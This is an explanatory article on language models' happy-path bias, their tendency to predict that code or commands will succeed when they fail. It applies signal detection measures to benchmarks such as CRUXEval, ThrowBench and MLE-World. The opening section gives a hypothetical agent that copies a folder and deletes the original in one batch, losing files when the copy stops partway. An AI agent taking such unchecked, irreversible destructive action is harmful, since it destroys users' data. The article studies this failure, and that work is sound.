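# Happy-Path Bias in Language Models' Predictions of Runtime Errors, Timeouts and Partial Completion

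## What it means to predict success when a program will fail

Happy-path bias is a language model's tendency to predict that a program or command will finish cleanly more readily than the evidence and the failure rate justify. It matters because people and software agents often ask models what code will do before it runs. Programmers use "happy path" for the course a program takes when nothing goes wrong. People tended to focus on that path before language models existed. *exLong* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on generating tests for program errors, notes that developers put most of their testing effort there.

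A two-line Python function is enough to show the mistake.

```python
def f(n, p):
    return n[p]

f([1, 2, 3], 4)
```

The function returns the item at position p of the list n. Python counts positions from 0, so a list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2, but this call uses position 4. Python stops with the message "IndexError: list index out of range" and returns nothing. Suppose a language model predicts that the call returns 3, the last item in the list. The function would return a value like that if the position existed. The model's answer is invented for illustration, but the function and its error come from a prompt in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026). The researchers found that models often missed errors, so they wrote the prompt to make models consider them.

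Stating what code or a command will do without running it is execution prediction, and the failures it has to cover come in several forms. The IndexError is an exception, an error that arises while a program runs and stops it unless the program handles it. Commands in a terminal report their result as a number, the exit code, where 0 means success by convention: `cp report.txt backup/` returns 0 after copying the file, and 1 if report.txt does not exist. A timeout is the stopping of a run, or of the wait for its answer, because a time limit has passed. Spiess and colleagues allowed their short programs 5 seconds, and the 11 programs that overran all contained infinite loops. An agent that gives up on a slow installation after a minute has also hit a timeout, though the installation may carry on without it. Partial completion means that an operation made some of its changes and then stopped.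 A command moves 100 files to another disk, say, the disk fills up after 60, and 40 files stay where they were. (An atomic operation, which makes all of its changes or none, cannot end like that.)

An agent here is software in which a language model chooses commands and a program carries them out. Often the agent can run a command and read the exit code, so a wrong prediction does little harm. It does more harm when the agent acts before it sees the result, for instance by sending several commands in one batch. For example, an agent might copy a folder to a second disk and delete the original in the same batch. If the copy stops at 60 of 100 files, the other 40 are lost. An agent that wrongly expected the copy to fail would have checked it before deleting anything and lost a few seconds. Because this decision depends on spotting failures, a model can be right about nearly every success and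 still be useless for it.

### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

Each prediction of success or failure lands in one of four cells once the run is over.

| | The run failed | The run finished cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: it fails | caught failure | false alarm |
| Prediction: it succeeds | miss | correct all-clear |

A miss is a run that failed after a prediction of success, and a false alarm is a run that succeeded after a prediction of failure. Failures include crashes, timeouts and partial completion, and the table does not record which kind the model predicted. A model that predicts a TypeError where Python raises an IndexError has still correctly predicted failure. Some studies use stricter marking. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models programs in a small C-like language, along with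 its formal rules, and asked whether each program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. They marked an answer wrong if it correctly predicted an error but named the wrong rule, so their accuracy figures do not separate misses and false alarms from failures that the model predicted but attributed to the wrong rule.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, can be almost the same for a predictor that catches half the failures and one that catches none. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands and 100 of them fail. A predictor that always answers "success" is right 900 times, so it scores 90% while missing every failure. A second predictor warns of 50 of the 100 failures and gives 45 false alarms on the 900 commands that succeed. It is right 905 times, so it scores 90.5%.

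A predictor can miss failures because it leans toward success or because it can't tell failing commands from working ones, and the number of misses alone doesn't show which. The second predictor misses 50 failures, but a coin toss, which favors neither answer, would also miss 50 on average.

### Separating lean from skill

Psychologists faced the same problem in experiments where people report whether they heard a faint tone. Someone who reports few tones may hear badly or may be reluctant to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes this separation as the theory's major contribution to psychology. The paper gives the example of factory inspectors, who tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, so trying to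 improve their ability to see faults would not help. Similarly, a model that cannot trace a program needs a different remedy from one that can trace it but rarely answers that it will crash.

The theory treats each prediction as a comparison between some amount of evidence for failure and a threshold. Above the threshold the answer is "it fails", below it "it succeeds". Failing runs tend to produce more evidence than clean runs, but the two spread out and overlap, and the simplest version of the theory gives both the shape of a normal curve with the same width. For a language model this evidence is a modelling device, and nobody has to locate it inside the network to use the theory. Let H be the share of failing runs that the model predicts will fail, and F the share of clean runs that it predicts will fail. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal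 curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.05) = −1.64 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), measures the model's ability to tell failing runs from clean ones. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and 0 means the model has no such ability. The second, c, measures whether the model leans toward predicting success or failure. It is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. With H and F defined as above, a positive c means a lean toward predicting success.

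For the predictor that caught 50 of 100 failures with 45 false alarms in 900 clean runs, H = 0.50 and F = 0.05. So d' = 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 and c = −(0 − 1.64)/2 = 0.82, which is moderate skill with a clear lean toward success. A second predictor with H = 0.55 and F = 0.45 has d' = 0.25 and c = 0, so it has no lean. It still misses 45 failures in 100, nearly as many as the first predictor's 50. Someone who saw only its answers on failing programs might well mistake these misses for happy-path bias.

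The next table applies several predictors to the same 1,000 commands.

| Predictor | Failures caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 by convention | no finite value |
| Moderate skill, leans toward success | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Same skill, no lean | 79 | 185 | 79.4% | 1.64 | 0 |
| Same skill, the lean that maximises accuracy | 30 | 14 | 91.6% | 1.64 | 1.34 |
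| Little skill, no lean | 55 | 405 | 55.0% | 0.25 | 0 |

Removing the moderately skilled predictor's bias toward success raises the number of failures it catches from 50 to 79 but lowers its accuracy by 11 points, well below that of the predictor that always predicts success. The "always success" row needs a convention for handling zero rates because z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set d' to 0 when H and F are both 0. They also describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to the counts of caught failures and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of failing and clean runs. Here it would give a sensible c of about 2.9 but a spurious d' of about 0.7, which arises only because clean runs outnumber failing ones.

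Language models with opposite habits can get nearly the same score. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formulas to when a model should call a tool. On one benchmark, the small models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that called for the tool and cases that did not. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time.

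A positive c doesn't by itself show bias, since some lean toward success is reasonable when most commands succeed. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021), a paper on mood disorders, gives the standard formula for the best threshold. Adapted to commands, it is c = ln(β)/d', where β is the ratio of clean to failing runs times the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss. If 10% of commands fail and both errors are equally harmful, β is 9, and the best c for a predictor with d' = 1.64 is 1.34. The predictor with c = 0.82 leans *less* toward success than it should if accuracy is the goal. If half the commands fail, the best c is 0, so 0.82 leans too far toward success. It also leans too far at 10% failures if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio that seems low for an agent that deletes files.

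The value of c also depends on how hard the test's failures are to spot. A model whose threshold sits 1.5 standard deviations above the average clean run has a c of 0 if the failures are blatant and centred at 3, because the midpoint between clean and failing runs is then 1.5. If the failures are subtle and centred at 1, the midpoint drops to 0.5 and c rises to 1, although the model has not changed. This is one reason Dong and colleagues warn against comparing c across benchmarks. The assumption of equal widths is also doubtful. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), a paper on models' confidence in their answers, found unequal widths in every model it examined. When the widths are unequal, d' shifts somewhat even if only the threshold moves. Checking the assumption requires graded answers, such as a stated probability of failure, because a single pair of H and F cannot show whether the widths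 are equal.

### What counts as evidence of bias

A study of this lean needs separate results for failing and clean runs. Failing programs alone give H but not F, and an H of 0.50 could come from either a predictor that leans toward success or a coin toss. *ThrowBench* (2025), a benchmark of 2,466 programs, contains mostly programs that throw exceptions and a few correct ones, so it is better suited to testing whether models can name an exception than to measuring lean. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) has a more useful design, in which each of 427 pieces of code received regular inputs, extreme but legal inputs, and invalid inputs that raise errors. Four reasoning models scored between 85% and 98% across the three types. Accuracy on regular inputs still does not give F directly, because a model that computes the wrong value for a clean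 run has made an error without raising a false alarm.

The report also has to include the failure rate, because it is needed to calculate the best c and because raw counts are misleading without it. Marinov and colleagues made five invalid programs from each valid one. On the longest programs, which a random generator had written, each model judged 4,920 invalid programs and 984 valid ones. The three strongest models each wrongly predicted success between 372 and 1,484 times and wrongly predicted an error between 341 and 453 times. Measured as rates, the models were too quick to predict an error on these programs, since they wrongly predicted success for 8–30% of the invalid programs and an error for 35–46% of the valid ones. The raw counts suggest a bias toward success because there were five times as many invalid programs as valid ones.

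Finally, the model must have been allowed to answer that the program fails. Spiess and colleagues originally asked for a value without mentioning exceptions. With that prompt, GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, named the right exception in about 15% of the runs that raised one. Adding an instruction about exceptions and one worked example raised the figure to about 81%, so most of the model's apparent inability to predict failure came from the prompt. However, with a fuller prompt that also included an instruction to track types, GPT-5.2 predicted exceptions in about 4% of the clean runs whose values it had previously got right.

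Subtler features of the wording also matter. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the effect named in its title for models deciding whether to refuse unsafe requests. A model may also prefer one answer word. Dong and colleagues tested this by reversing their questions so that "No" meant "act". They found that a preference for the word "No" explained most of the apparent reluctance to act in 4 of 16 models, while the other 12 stayed reluctant under both wordings. The equivalent check for happy-path bias is to ask both "Will this fail?" and "Will this finish cleanly?" about the same runs and see whether the model favors success under both wordings.

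## Predicting exceptions in short programs

Happy-path bias is easiest to look for in short programs, because a researcher can run each one in a few seconds and compare the result with the prediction. For *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs*, Bieber, Goel and colleagues (2022) ran 2.44 million Python programming-contest submissions once each, on a sample input, with a one-second limit. They recorded each result as "no error" or one of 25 kinds of failure, including timeouts. They found that 93.4% of the programs finished without an error.

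Bieber and colleagues removed error-free programs from the test set until they made up about half of it, so that always predicting "no error" would not score well. They also trained their networks on equal numbers of failing and error-free programs, which removed the advantage a network would have gained on the original mix by predicting "no error" more often.

The networks were small and learned only this task. A transformer, the kind of network that today's language models use, predicted the right outcome for 63.6% of the test programs. The best network, which reached 73.8%, imitates an interpreter, the software that runs Python code line by line. It starts with all the probability on the first line and at each step passes it on to the next line, to the branches of a condition, or to a node that represents an error. After up to 174 steps, the probability at the end of the program is the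 predicted chance of a clean finish, and the probability at the error node is the predicted chance of a failure.

The best network also received a written description of the possible inputs, but none of the networks received the actual input, so some of their wrong predictions are hard to count as mistakes. One contest program goes through a list at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and its loop runs one step too far if the list has an odd number of items. A network without the description predicted "no error" with 81% confidence. The sample input crashed the program, but the prediction would have been correct for a list of even length. Testing whether a model can trace a program requires giving it the input.

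Later methods did so, and still followed a path through the program. Le, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *CODEFLOW*, trained a network to predict which lines would run on a given input, and treated a predicted path that never reached the exit as a crash. Patel, Yadavally and colleagues (2025), in *Planning a Large Language Model for Static Detection of Runtime Errors in Code Snippets*, told a language model to step through the code, pausing at each branch to check the values of the variables. Both methods allow a path to end in a crash, but the most widely used test of general language models does not.

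### CRUXEval and ThrowBench

That test is CRUXEval, which Spiess and colleagues describe as the standard academic benchmark for predicting outputs. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built it by having the language model Code Llama 34B write 102,000 small Python functions, along with inputs for them. They ran the functions, filtered them and drew 800 at random from those that passed. The filter removed any function that took longer than 2 seconds or ended in an uncaught exception. It also removed functions with difficult arithmetic, because they wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute. In the main task, the model being tested sees a function of 3 to 13 lines and an input, and must predict the function's return value. GPT-4 got 63% right in early 2024, and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-5.2 later got about 99%.

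The benchmark has no failing runs, so it cannot measure H, the share of failing runs that a model identifies as failing. A model loses a point for wrongly predicting an exception, just as it would for a wrong value, but loses nothing by never predicting one. GPT-5.2's 99% score therefore doesn't measure whether it predicts crashes.

By contrast, only 221 of the 2,466 programs in *ThrowBench* (9%) finish without an exception. Its programs also come from contest submissions, in Python, Java, C# and Ruby, and have a median length of 18 lines. The researchers kept programs that crashed on a test input and sampled them to balance the languages and the 37 types of exception. They then added about a tenth as many clean programs for each language. Each prompt contained the code, the input and a list of possible answers, including "no_exception". The six open models they tested had 7 to 34 billion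 parameters, and their F1 scores ranged from 19% for CodeLlama, the largest, to 38% for Qwen2.5 Coder.

F1 combines two measures. For a given answer, such as "IndexError", precision P is the share of the model's "IndexError" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of programs with an IndexError for which the model gives that answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if both P and R are high, so it penalises a model that always gives the same answer. However, it does not show which of the two is low, which a reader needs to know to identify a bias toward one answer. Qwen2.5 Coder's F1 for the answer "no exception" was 30.5% on the 834 Python programs, of which 759 fail and 75 are clean. The next table gives two invented models with about the same F1.

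| | Programs called clean | Failures missed (of 759) | False alarms (of 75) | F1 for "no exception" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls programs clean too readily | 417 | 342 | 0 | 30.5% |
| Hardly ever calls a program clean | 14 | 0 | 61 | 31.5% |

One of these models misses 45% of the failures, while the other misses none but gives a false alarm on 81% of the clean programs. Qwen2.5 Coder could be like either one, or somewhere in between. *ThrowBench* reports precision and recall for each model's answers as a whole but only F1 for each type of outcome, so its published scores don't show whether a model tends to miss failures or raise false alarms. The overall scores also count a correctly predicted crash as an error if the model names the wrong exception.

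The scores are more useful for showing which failures are hard to predict. All six models did relatively well on division by zero, with an F1 of up to 73% in C#. None scored above 17% on Java's NullPointerException, which a program throws when it tries to use an object that isn't there. This might be because a zero is often visible near the division, while a missing object may result from something many lines earlier.

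### How Spiess and colleagues made functions fail

Spiess and colleagues put failures back into CRUXEval. They changed each function's original input in ways that suit its type, such as altering a number or lengthening a list, then discarded duplicates and ran the function on each new input. They added inputs that returned a value to the main test set, up to 10 new ones per function. Inputs that raised an exception went into a separate set, along with the exception's type and message. There were enough clean inputs for 684 functions, which gives 7,524 clean runs including the original inputs. The counts for the separate set add up to 834 failing runs.

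This method has a large advantage over collecting buggy programs. The failing functions come from the same source as the clean ones and have the same length and style, so a model can't recognise a failing run from the general look of the code. It has to work out what the function does with the particular input. However, the failures are somewhat artificial, since many result from inputs that the function's author would never have passed to it.

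The researchers graded the answers on failing runs in two ways. A "strict" match had to contain the right exception's name, its message, or a phrase that clearly refers to it, such as "infinite" for an infinite loop. An "any" match only had to name some exception, so the share of "any" matches is H.

The study tested 14 models on clean runs but only three on the failing ones: GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model from August 2025. With CRUXEval's original prompt, GPT-5 Nano named the right exception in 72.0% of the failing runs, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 14.8% for GPT-5.2. The any-match figures, which count a prediction of any exception as correct, were at most about 2 points higher. So when these models predicted an exception, they nearly always named the right one, and almost all of their errors came from predicting no exception at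 all.

On clean runs with the same prompt, GPT-5 Nano gave the right value 96.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 99.3% and GPT-5.2 81.4%. All three did much worse on failing runs. Happy-path bias would explain this gap, but crashes may also be harder to trace than returned values.

### Results by type of exception

The models' results varied greatly by exception. The table gives strict matches for the original prompt. The bottom row also includes 23 runs with rarer exceptions.

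| Exception | Typical cause | Runs | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeError | adding a number to a piece of text | 358 | 56.0% | 5.3% | 27.7% |
| ValueError | converting "abc" to a number | 152 | 81.6% | 15.1% | 75.7% |
| IndexError | reading past the end of a list | 138 | 95.5% | 24.6% | 61.6% |
| AttributeError | calling a method that the value lacks | 73 | 94.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
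| KeyError | looking up a missing dictionary entry | 54 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| Timeout | an infinite loop | 36 | 27.8% | 0% | 63.9% |
| All | | 834 | 72.0% | 14.8% | 48.6% |

TypeErrors make up 43% of the failing runs, so they lower the totals. If the six types in the table counted equally, Gemini 3 Pro would score 59% instead of 49%. Spiess and colleagues say TypeErrors are hard to predict partly because they are varied, since Python raises them for anything from a wrong number of arguments to a loop over something that isn't a collection. Python also doesn't require programmers to declare types, so a model has to keep track of each variable's type as well as its value. AttributeErrors usually depend on types too. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were poor at predicting them, but GPT-5 Nano predicted almost all.

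GPT-5.2 was marked right on 83% of KeyErrors but on no more than a quarter of any other common exception type. KeyErrors made up 6% of the failing runs but 45 of the 123 exceptions it was credited with predicting. The marking may explain this. An answer counted as right if it contained the exception's message anywhere, and Python's message for a KeyError is just the missing key. The models also had to repeat the function call, including the input, in their answers. If the missing key was part of the input, an answer that wrongly predicted a clean finish could still count as a match. Spiess and colleagues warn that their text matching may have introduced errors. Excluding KeyErrors, GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 78 of 780 runs, or 10%.

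The timeout figures are also uncertain. Python raises no exception for an infinite loop, so a model could not have known that the researchers called it "TimeoutError". Every correct answer with the original prompt used the word "infinite". The 36 runs come from only 11 functions, all with infinite loops, so they don't show how well models predict that a long but finite computation will exceed its time limit.

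### The prompt experiment

CRUXEval's original prompt gives the model a function and an unfinished statement such as `assert f("x9j") == ??`. The model has to replace the question marks with a literal, a plain value such as 17 or "x9ja". The instructions require the output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete" and forbid extra information. In the two worked examples that follow, both functions return a value. Gu and colleagues had removed every function that raised an exception, so they had no reason to mention exceptions. But a function that crashes has no output, so for the 834 failing runs no answer fully follows the instructions.

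Spiess and colleagues therefore tried three other prompts. In the first, they told the model to write the exception's type and message if the code raised one, and gave the n[p] function from the start of the first section as an example. In the second, they told the model to analyse the type and value of every variable but did not mention exceptions. The third combined the two. The table gives strict matches on the failing runs, with any matches in brackets.

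| Prompt | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% (73.2%) | 14.8% (14.8%) | 48.6% (50.7%) |
| With exceptions | 88.5% (93.7%) | 80.6% (88.6%) | 98.2% (98.9%) |
| With types | 73.5% (74.7%) | 15.6% (15.7%) | 81.9% (84.4%) |
| With both | 89.9% (95.9%) | 81.3% (91.1%) | 98.9% (99.6%) |

Mentioning exceptions made the largest difference for every model. It even helped more with TypeErrors than the instruction about types did. The example in the prompt was an IndexError, so the models were not just copying it when they predicted TypeErrors.

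A prompt that makes models look for exceptions could also make them predict exceptions that don't occur. Spiess and colleagues checked this by using the combined prompt on the clean runs. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy rose from 96.6% to 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.3%, so both models improved on failing runs without losing accuracy on clean ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.0%. It now predicted false exceptions in roughly 4% of the cases it had previously got right, but this explains only part of the drop, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

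With GPT-5.2, the combined prompt raises the share of exactly right answers by 66.5 points on failing runs and lowers it by 5.4 points on clean ones, so its net effect depends on how often programs fail. The two effects cancel out when about 7.5% of runs fail. Of the contest programs that Bieber and colleagues collected, 6.6% failed, so on a similar mix the prompt would leave overall accuracy about the same. It is still the better choice for someone who cares more about missing a crash than about getting a value wrong.

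GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2% on CRUXEval's own inputs, but only from 79.6% to 76.0% on the altered inputs. With the original prompt and inputs, its accuracy also fell to 75.8% when the researchers renamed the variables and to 76.4% when they rewrote the code without changing what it does. A model that had seen the benchmark's questions and answers during training would show this pattern, although Spiess and colleagues did not test for that. Whatever the cause, 76–80% is probably a better estimate than 99% of how well GPT-5.2 could trace these functions in this setup.

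### Could the models see the crashes?

Spiess and colleagues suspect that the models followed the original prompt too literally and produced a plausible value because it asked for one. The models may instead have failed to notice the crashes. The misses would then come from a lack of skill, and someone who needs reliable warnings would need a better model rather than a better prompt.

For GPT-5.2, the first explanation fits most of the misses. It predicted some exception in 123 of the 834 failing runs with the original prompt, and in about 740 of the same runs once the prompt mentioned exceptions. Its accuracy on failing runs also caught up with its accuracy on clean ones. With the combined prompt, it named the right exception in 81% of failing runs and gave the right value in 76% of clean runs. If crashes were much harder for it to trace than returned values, a large gap would have remained.

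But the demand for a literal did not stop models from reporting exceptions. GPT-5 Nano received the same original prompt and reported 73% of them. Gemini 3 Pro reported 49%, including 62% of the IndexErrors but only 28% of the TypeErrors. If it had been suppressing exceptions just to obey the format, it should have suppressed all types of exception equally. The instruction to analyse types raised its total to 82%, even though that prompt still asked for a literal and didn't mention exceptions. Apparently, Gemini 3 Pro reported crashes when it detected them, but missed many because it didn't check the types. The same instruction had almost no effect on GPT-5.2.

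The original prompt did not tell models that they could report an exception, and it did not remind them to check types. Of the two larger models, GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have been affected most by the first omission, and Gemini 3 Pro about equally by both.

Telling a model how to report an exception also suggests that exceptions will occur. Both original examples finish cleanly, so a model could infer that the test contains only clean runs. The new prompt has one clean example and one crash. The improvement could therefore come from permission to report a crash or from a higher expectation of crashes, and only the second would be a change in lean in the previous section's sense. The experiment can't separate the two, because the new prompt added the instruction and the crash example together. One could separate them by explaining how to report an exception while stating that exceptions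 are rare. If the model still caught most of the crashes, permission would be the main factor.

The formulas for d′ and c can be used to roughly estimate the size of the change. With the combined prompt, GPT-5.2 has an H of 0.91. If its F is 0.04, then d′ is 3.1 and c is 0.2, so it distinguishes failing runs from clean ones well and leans only slightly toward predicting success. (The 4% covers only runs that it had previously got right, so the real F may be higher, which would make c even lower.) With the original prompt, H is 0.15 and F is unreported, but any F between 0.1% and 4% gives a c between 1.4 and 2.1, a strong lean toward predicting success. The same range of F gives a d′ between 0.7 and 2.0, which is also lower than with the combined prompt. This doesn't establish that the model was less able to detect crashes, because a prompt that suppresses reports of clear crashes as well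 as doubtful ones lowers the calculated d′ even if the model's ability is unchanged.

Marinov and colleagues offered both outcomes from the start, telling models to answer either "success" or "error". On the longest programs, the three strongest models had higher rates of false alarms than of misses. This suggests that language models don't have a large bias toward success under every prompt. It doesn't rule out a smaller bias, particularly since they tested different models on a different programming language.

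Their study also found a limit on skill that changes in wording are unlikely to remove. Models did especially badly when the rules they were given swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction, for example, because they tended to rely on the usual meanings instead of the rules. Spiess and colleagues found a different limit on clean runs. Averaged over their 14 models, accuracy was 59% when the run involved at most one decision, such as a condition to check, and 34% when it involved more than 27. Models that fail to follow a program in this way will miss some crashes even if they have no bias toward predicting success.

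### GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning by default

Oddly, GPT-5 Nano, a small model, did much better than OpenAI's flagship. Spiess and colleagues propose that GPT-5 Nano may be a quantized version of GPT-5, with parameters stored at lower precision, and that quantization made it less prone to overfitting. OpenAI's documentation points to a simpler explanation.

Current language models can generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, gives the default setting for GPT-5.2 as "none". Microsoft's reference page, *ReasoningEffort type*, says that all models before GPT-5.1 default to "medium" and do not support "none". GPT-5 Nano is one of those earlier models. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for all three models to match how developers work. They therefore almost certainly compared a small model that reasoned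 before answering, GPT-5 Nano, with a large one that did not, GPT-5.2.

The prompt would have made this worse. OpenAI advises developers who use the "none" setting to encourage the model to think or outline its steps in the answer, but CRUXEval's prompt forbids any extra information. GPT-5.2 therefore had to start its answer without first working through the function, and the prompt's examples strongly suggest that the answer begins with a value. A model that reasons first can find the crash before it answers and then work out how to fit it into the required format.

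The lack of reasoning readily explains GPT-5.2's weaker results on clean runs. It explains the missed exceptions less well, because GPT-5.2 named 81% of them without reasoning once the prompt mentioned exceptions. Most likely, the lack of reasoning made the model more dependent on the prompt's examples. Running GPT-5.2 with the original prompt and reasoning set to "medium" would be an easy test of this, but Spiess and colleagues report no such run. Their 14.8% is best read as the result of one unfavourable combination of prompt and settings, not as a measure of GPT-5.2's ability to predict exceptions.

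The prompt's wording can still matter when a model reasons. GPT-5 Nano presumably reasoned throughout, yet mentioning exceptions in the prompt raised its any-match score on failing runs from 73% to 94%.

### Newer models

All three models are now out of date. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-5.2 describes the model as a previous frontier model and recommends a newer one. Running without reasoning probably held GPT-5.2 back, and OpenAI has removed that option from GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. No one seems to have published a rerun of the prompt experiment on any later model. Newer models are very likely better at tracing 13-line functions, which Gemini 3 Pro already traced almost perfectly when they ran without errors. It is much less clear whether newer models would report a crash when asked only for a value.

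The closest later measurement shows a lean in the opposite direction. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, collected pairs of Java methods, one with a bug that can throw an exception and the other with that bug repaired. They showed models one method at a time and asked whether it was the defective version. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right about 69% of the time, but they recognised only 41.2% of the repaired methods as free of the defect. If half of the methods were defective, the models must have flagged about 97% of the defective ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about −1.0, where a negative c indicates a lean toward predicting failure.

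This doesn't directly contradict the results for GPT-5.2, because the task differs in ways that favor an answer of "defective". The models saw no input, so they had to judge whether something could go wrong rather than whether it did. Many repaired methods can still crash on some input, and Eslamloo and Roy note that a repaired method may still throw the same exception at another point. The question was also explicitly about defects, so a model might answer "defective" when in doubt, much as a cautious code reviewer would.

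Eslamloo and Roy also showed models both versions of a method and asked which one was defective. Exactly one was, so a general tendency to call code defective couldn't help. Repairs usually add code, so always choosing the shorter version would be right 84.7% of the time. But on the 36 real pairs where the repair had not made the method longer, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still right more than 94% of the time. The models could therefore often tell the defective code from the repaired code, even though they had called most of the repaired methods defective when they saw them alone. This doesn't prove that they could have found the bug without seeing the repair, which gave them extra information.

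## Predicting crashes and timeouts in long-running programs

Running a short function to check a prediction takes almost no time, but a script that trains a machine-learning model may run for an hour before it crashes on a misspelled column name. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the results of such scripts before they run. The model was built for AIDE, an agent that drafts machine-learning scripts, runs them, debugs the ones that fail and tries to improve the ones that work. In eight-hour trials without predictions, AIDE ran about 145 scripts per trial. Of these, 13% finished cleanly, 84% crashed and 3% timed out. The timeouts took up half of the time spent running scripts.

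MLE-World is a language world model, meaning a language model that predicts what an environment will return after an action. Here the action is running a script. Ko and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it further on logged runs. It receives the script, a list of the installed packages, a summary of the data files and the time limit. It then outputs four things in a fixed order:

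- the class of exception, or "None" for a clean run
- the text that the terminal would show, such as a training log or an error message
- the validation score, which measures how well the trained model does on data kept aside for checking
- whether the script writes a file of answers to submit

The logged runs came from 17 tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from public data-science competitions. Five language models of different sizes wrote the scripts. Ko and colleagues removed duplicates and runs that had failed for outside reasons, such as a lost network connection, and trained MLE-World on the remaining 497,056. More of these runs failed than succeeded: 52.3% crashed, 7.0% timed out or stopped on an interruption, and 40.7% finished cleanly.

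### Results for clean runs, crashes and timeouts

Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World and two much larger models on 1,700 scripts kept out of MLE-World's training, 100 for each task. The larger models received no extra training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned at length before answering, and Qwen3-Coder-Next answered directly. The prompt included instructions for reporting an exception and for answering "EXC_TimeoutError" if the script would exceed its time limit. The models therefore had permission to predict failure, which made a large difference in the experiment by Spiess and colleagues. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right class.

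| Actual result | Scripts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next | MLE-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 525 | 59.6% | 43.2% | 95.6% |
| Crash | 1,094 | 58.8% | 20.2% | 83.7% |
| Timeout or interruption | 81 | 21.0% | 24.7% | 61.7% |
| All | 1,700 | 57.2% | 27.5% | 86.4% |

Neither of the larger models simply favored predicting success. Qwen3-Coder-Next always named a class, so it must have predicted failure for the 56.8% of clean scripts it got wrong. DeepSeek got 40.4% of the clean scripts wrong, but it gave no class for 6.4% of the 1,700 scripts. Even if all of those were clean, it still predicted failure for about 20% of the clean scripts.

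Qwen3-Coder-Next almost certainly leaned toward predicting failure. Its false-alarm rate was 57%, so its c could be positive only if it flagged fewer than 43% of the failing scripts. It would then have predicted failure more often for clean scripts than for failing ones, which is worse than guessing.

The crash figures count a prediction as correct only if it names the exact class of failure, so they don't show how often the models predicted no failure at all. Qwen3-Coder-Next could have missed anywhere from none to 80% of the crashes in this way, and DeepSeek from none to 41%. On the short functions of the previous section, models that predicted an exception nearly always named the right one. They are less likely to do so here, because the scripts are much longer (the median in the training data was 203 lines) and there are 81 kinds of failure to choose from. DeepSeek could lean toward predicting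 either success or failure.

Some tendency to predict failure was also justified, since 69% of the test scripts failed. The prompt did not give this rate, so the two larger models could not have known it. Always answering "None" would have been correct for 30.9% of the scripts, slightly more than Qwen3-Coder-Next got right.

MLE-World predicted failures well because it had learned from similar runs. It gave false alarms on at most 4.4% of the clean scripts and caught at least 82% of the failures, which gives a d′ of at least 2.6 and a c of at most 0.4. Because most of the scripts fail, the c that maximises accuracy is negative. By the formula for the best threshold, MLE-World would lean too far toward success for this mix of scripts unless it caught about 98% of the failures. The published figures are consistent with that catch rate, but also with a mild happy-path bias, even though the model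 was trained mostly on failures.

Its accuracy depended heavily on the type of crash:

| Exception | Scripts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next | MLE-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxError | 161 | 66.5% | 29.2% | 100% |
| NameError | 115 | 90.4% | 77.4% | 98.3% |
| ValueError | 230 | 53.0% | 4.3% | 78.3% |
| TypeError | 133 | 49.6% | 0.8% | 76.7% |
| IndexError | 26 | 46.2% | 26.9% | 50.0% |

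A SyntaxError is a mistake in the written code, such as a missing bracket, and a NameError often comes from using a variable that the script never defined. Reading the script is enough to find either one. MLE-World predicted every SyntaxError, even though they made up only 8% of the crashes in its training data. It was worst at predicting IndexErrors, whereas GPT-5 Nano predicted nearly all the IndexErrors in short functions. This is probably because the short functions came with their complete input, while MLE-World saw only a summary of the data files.

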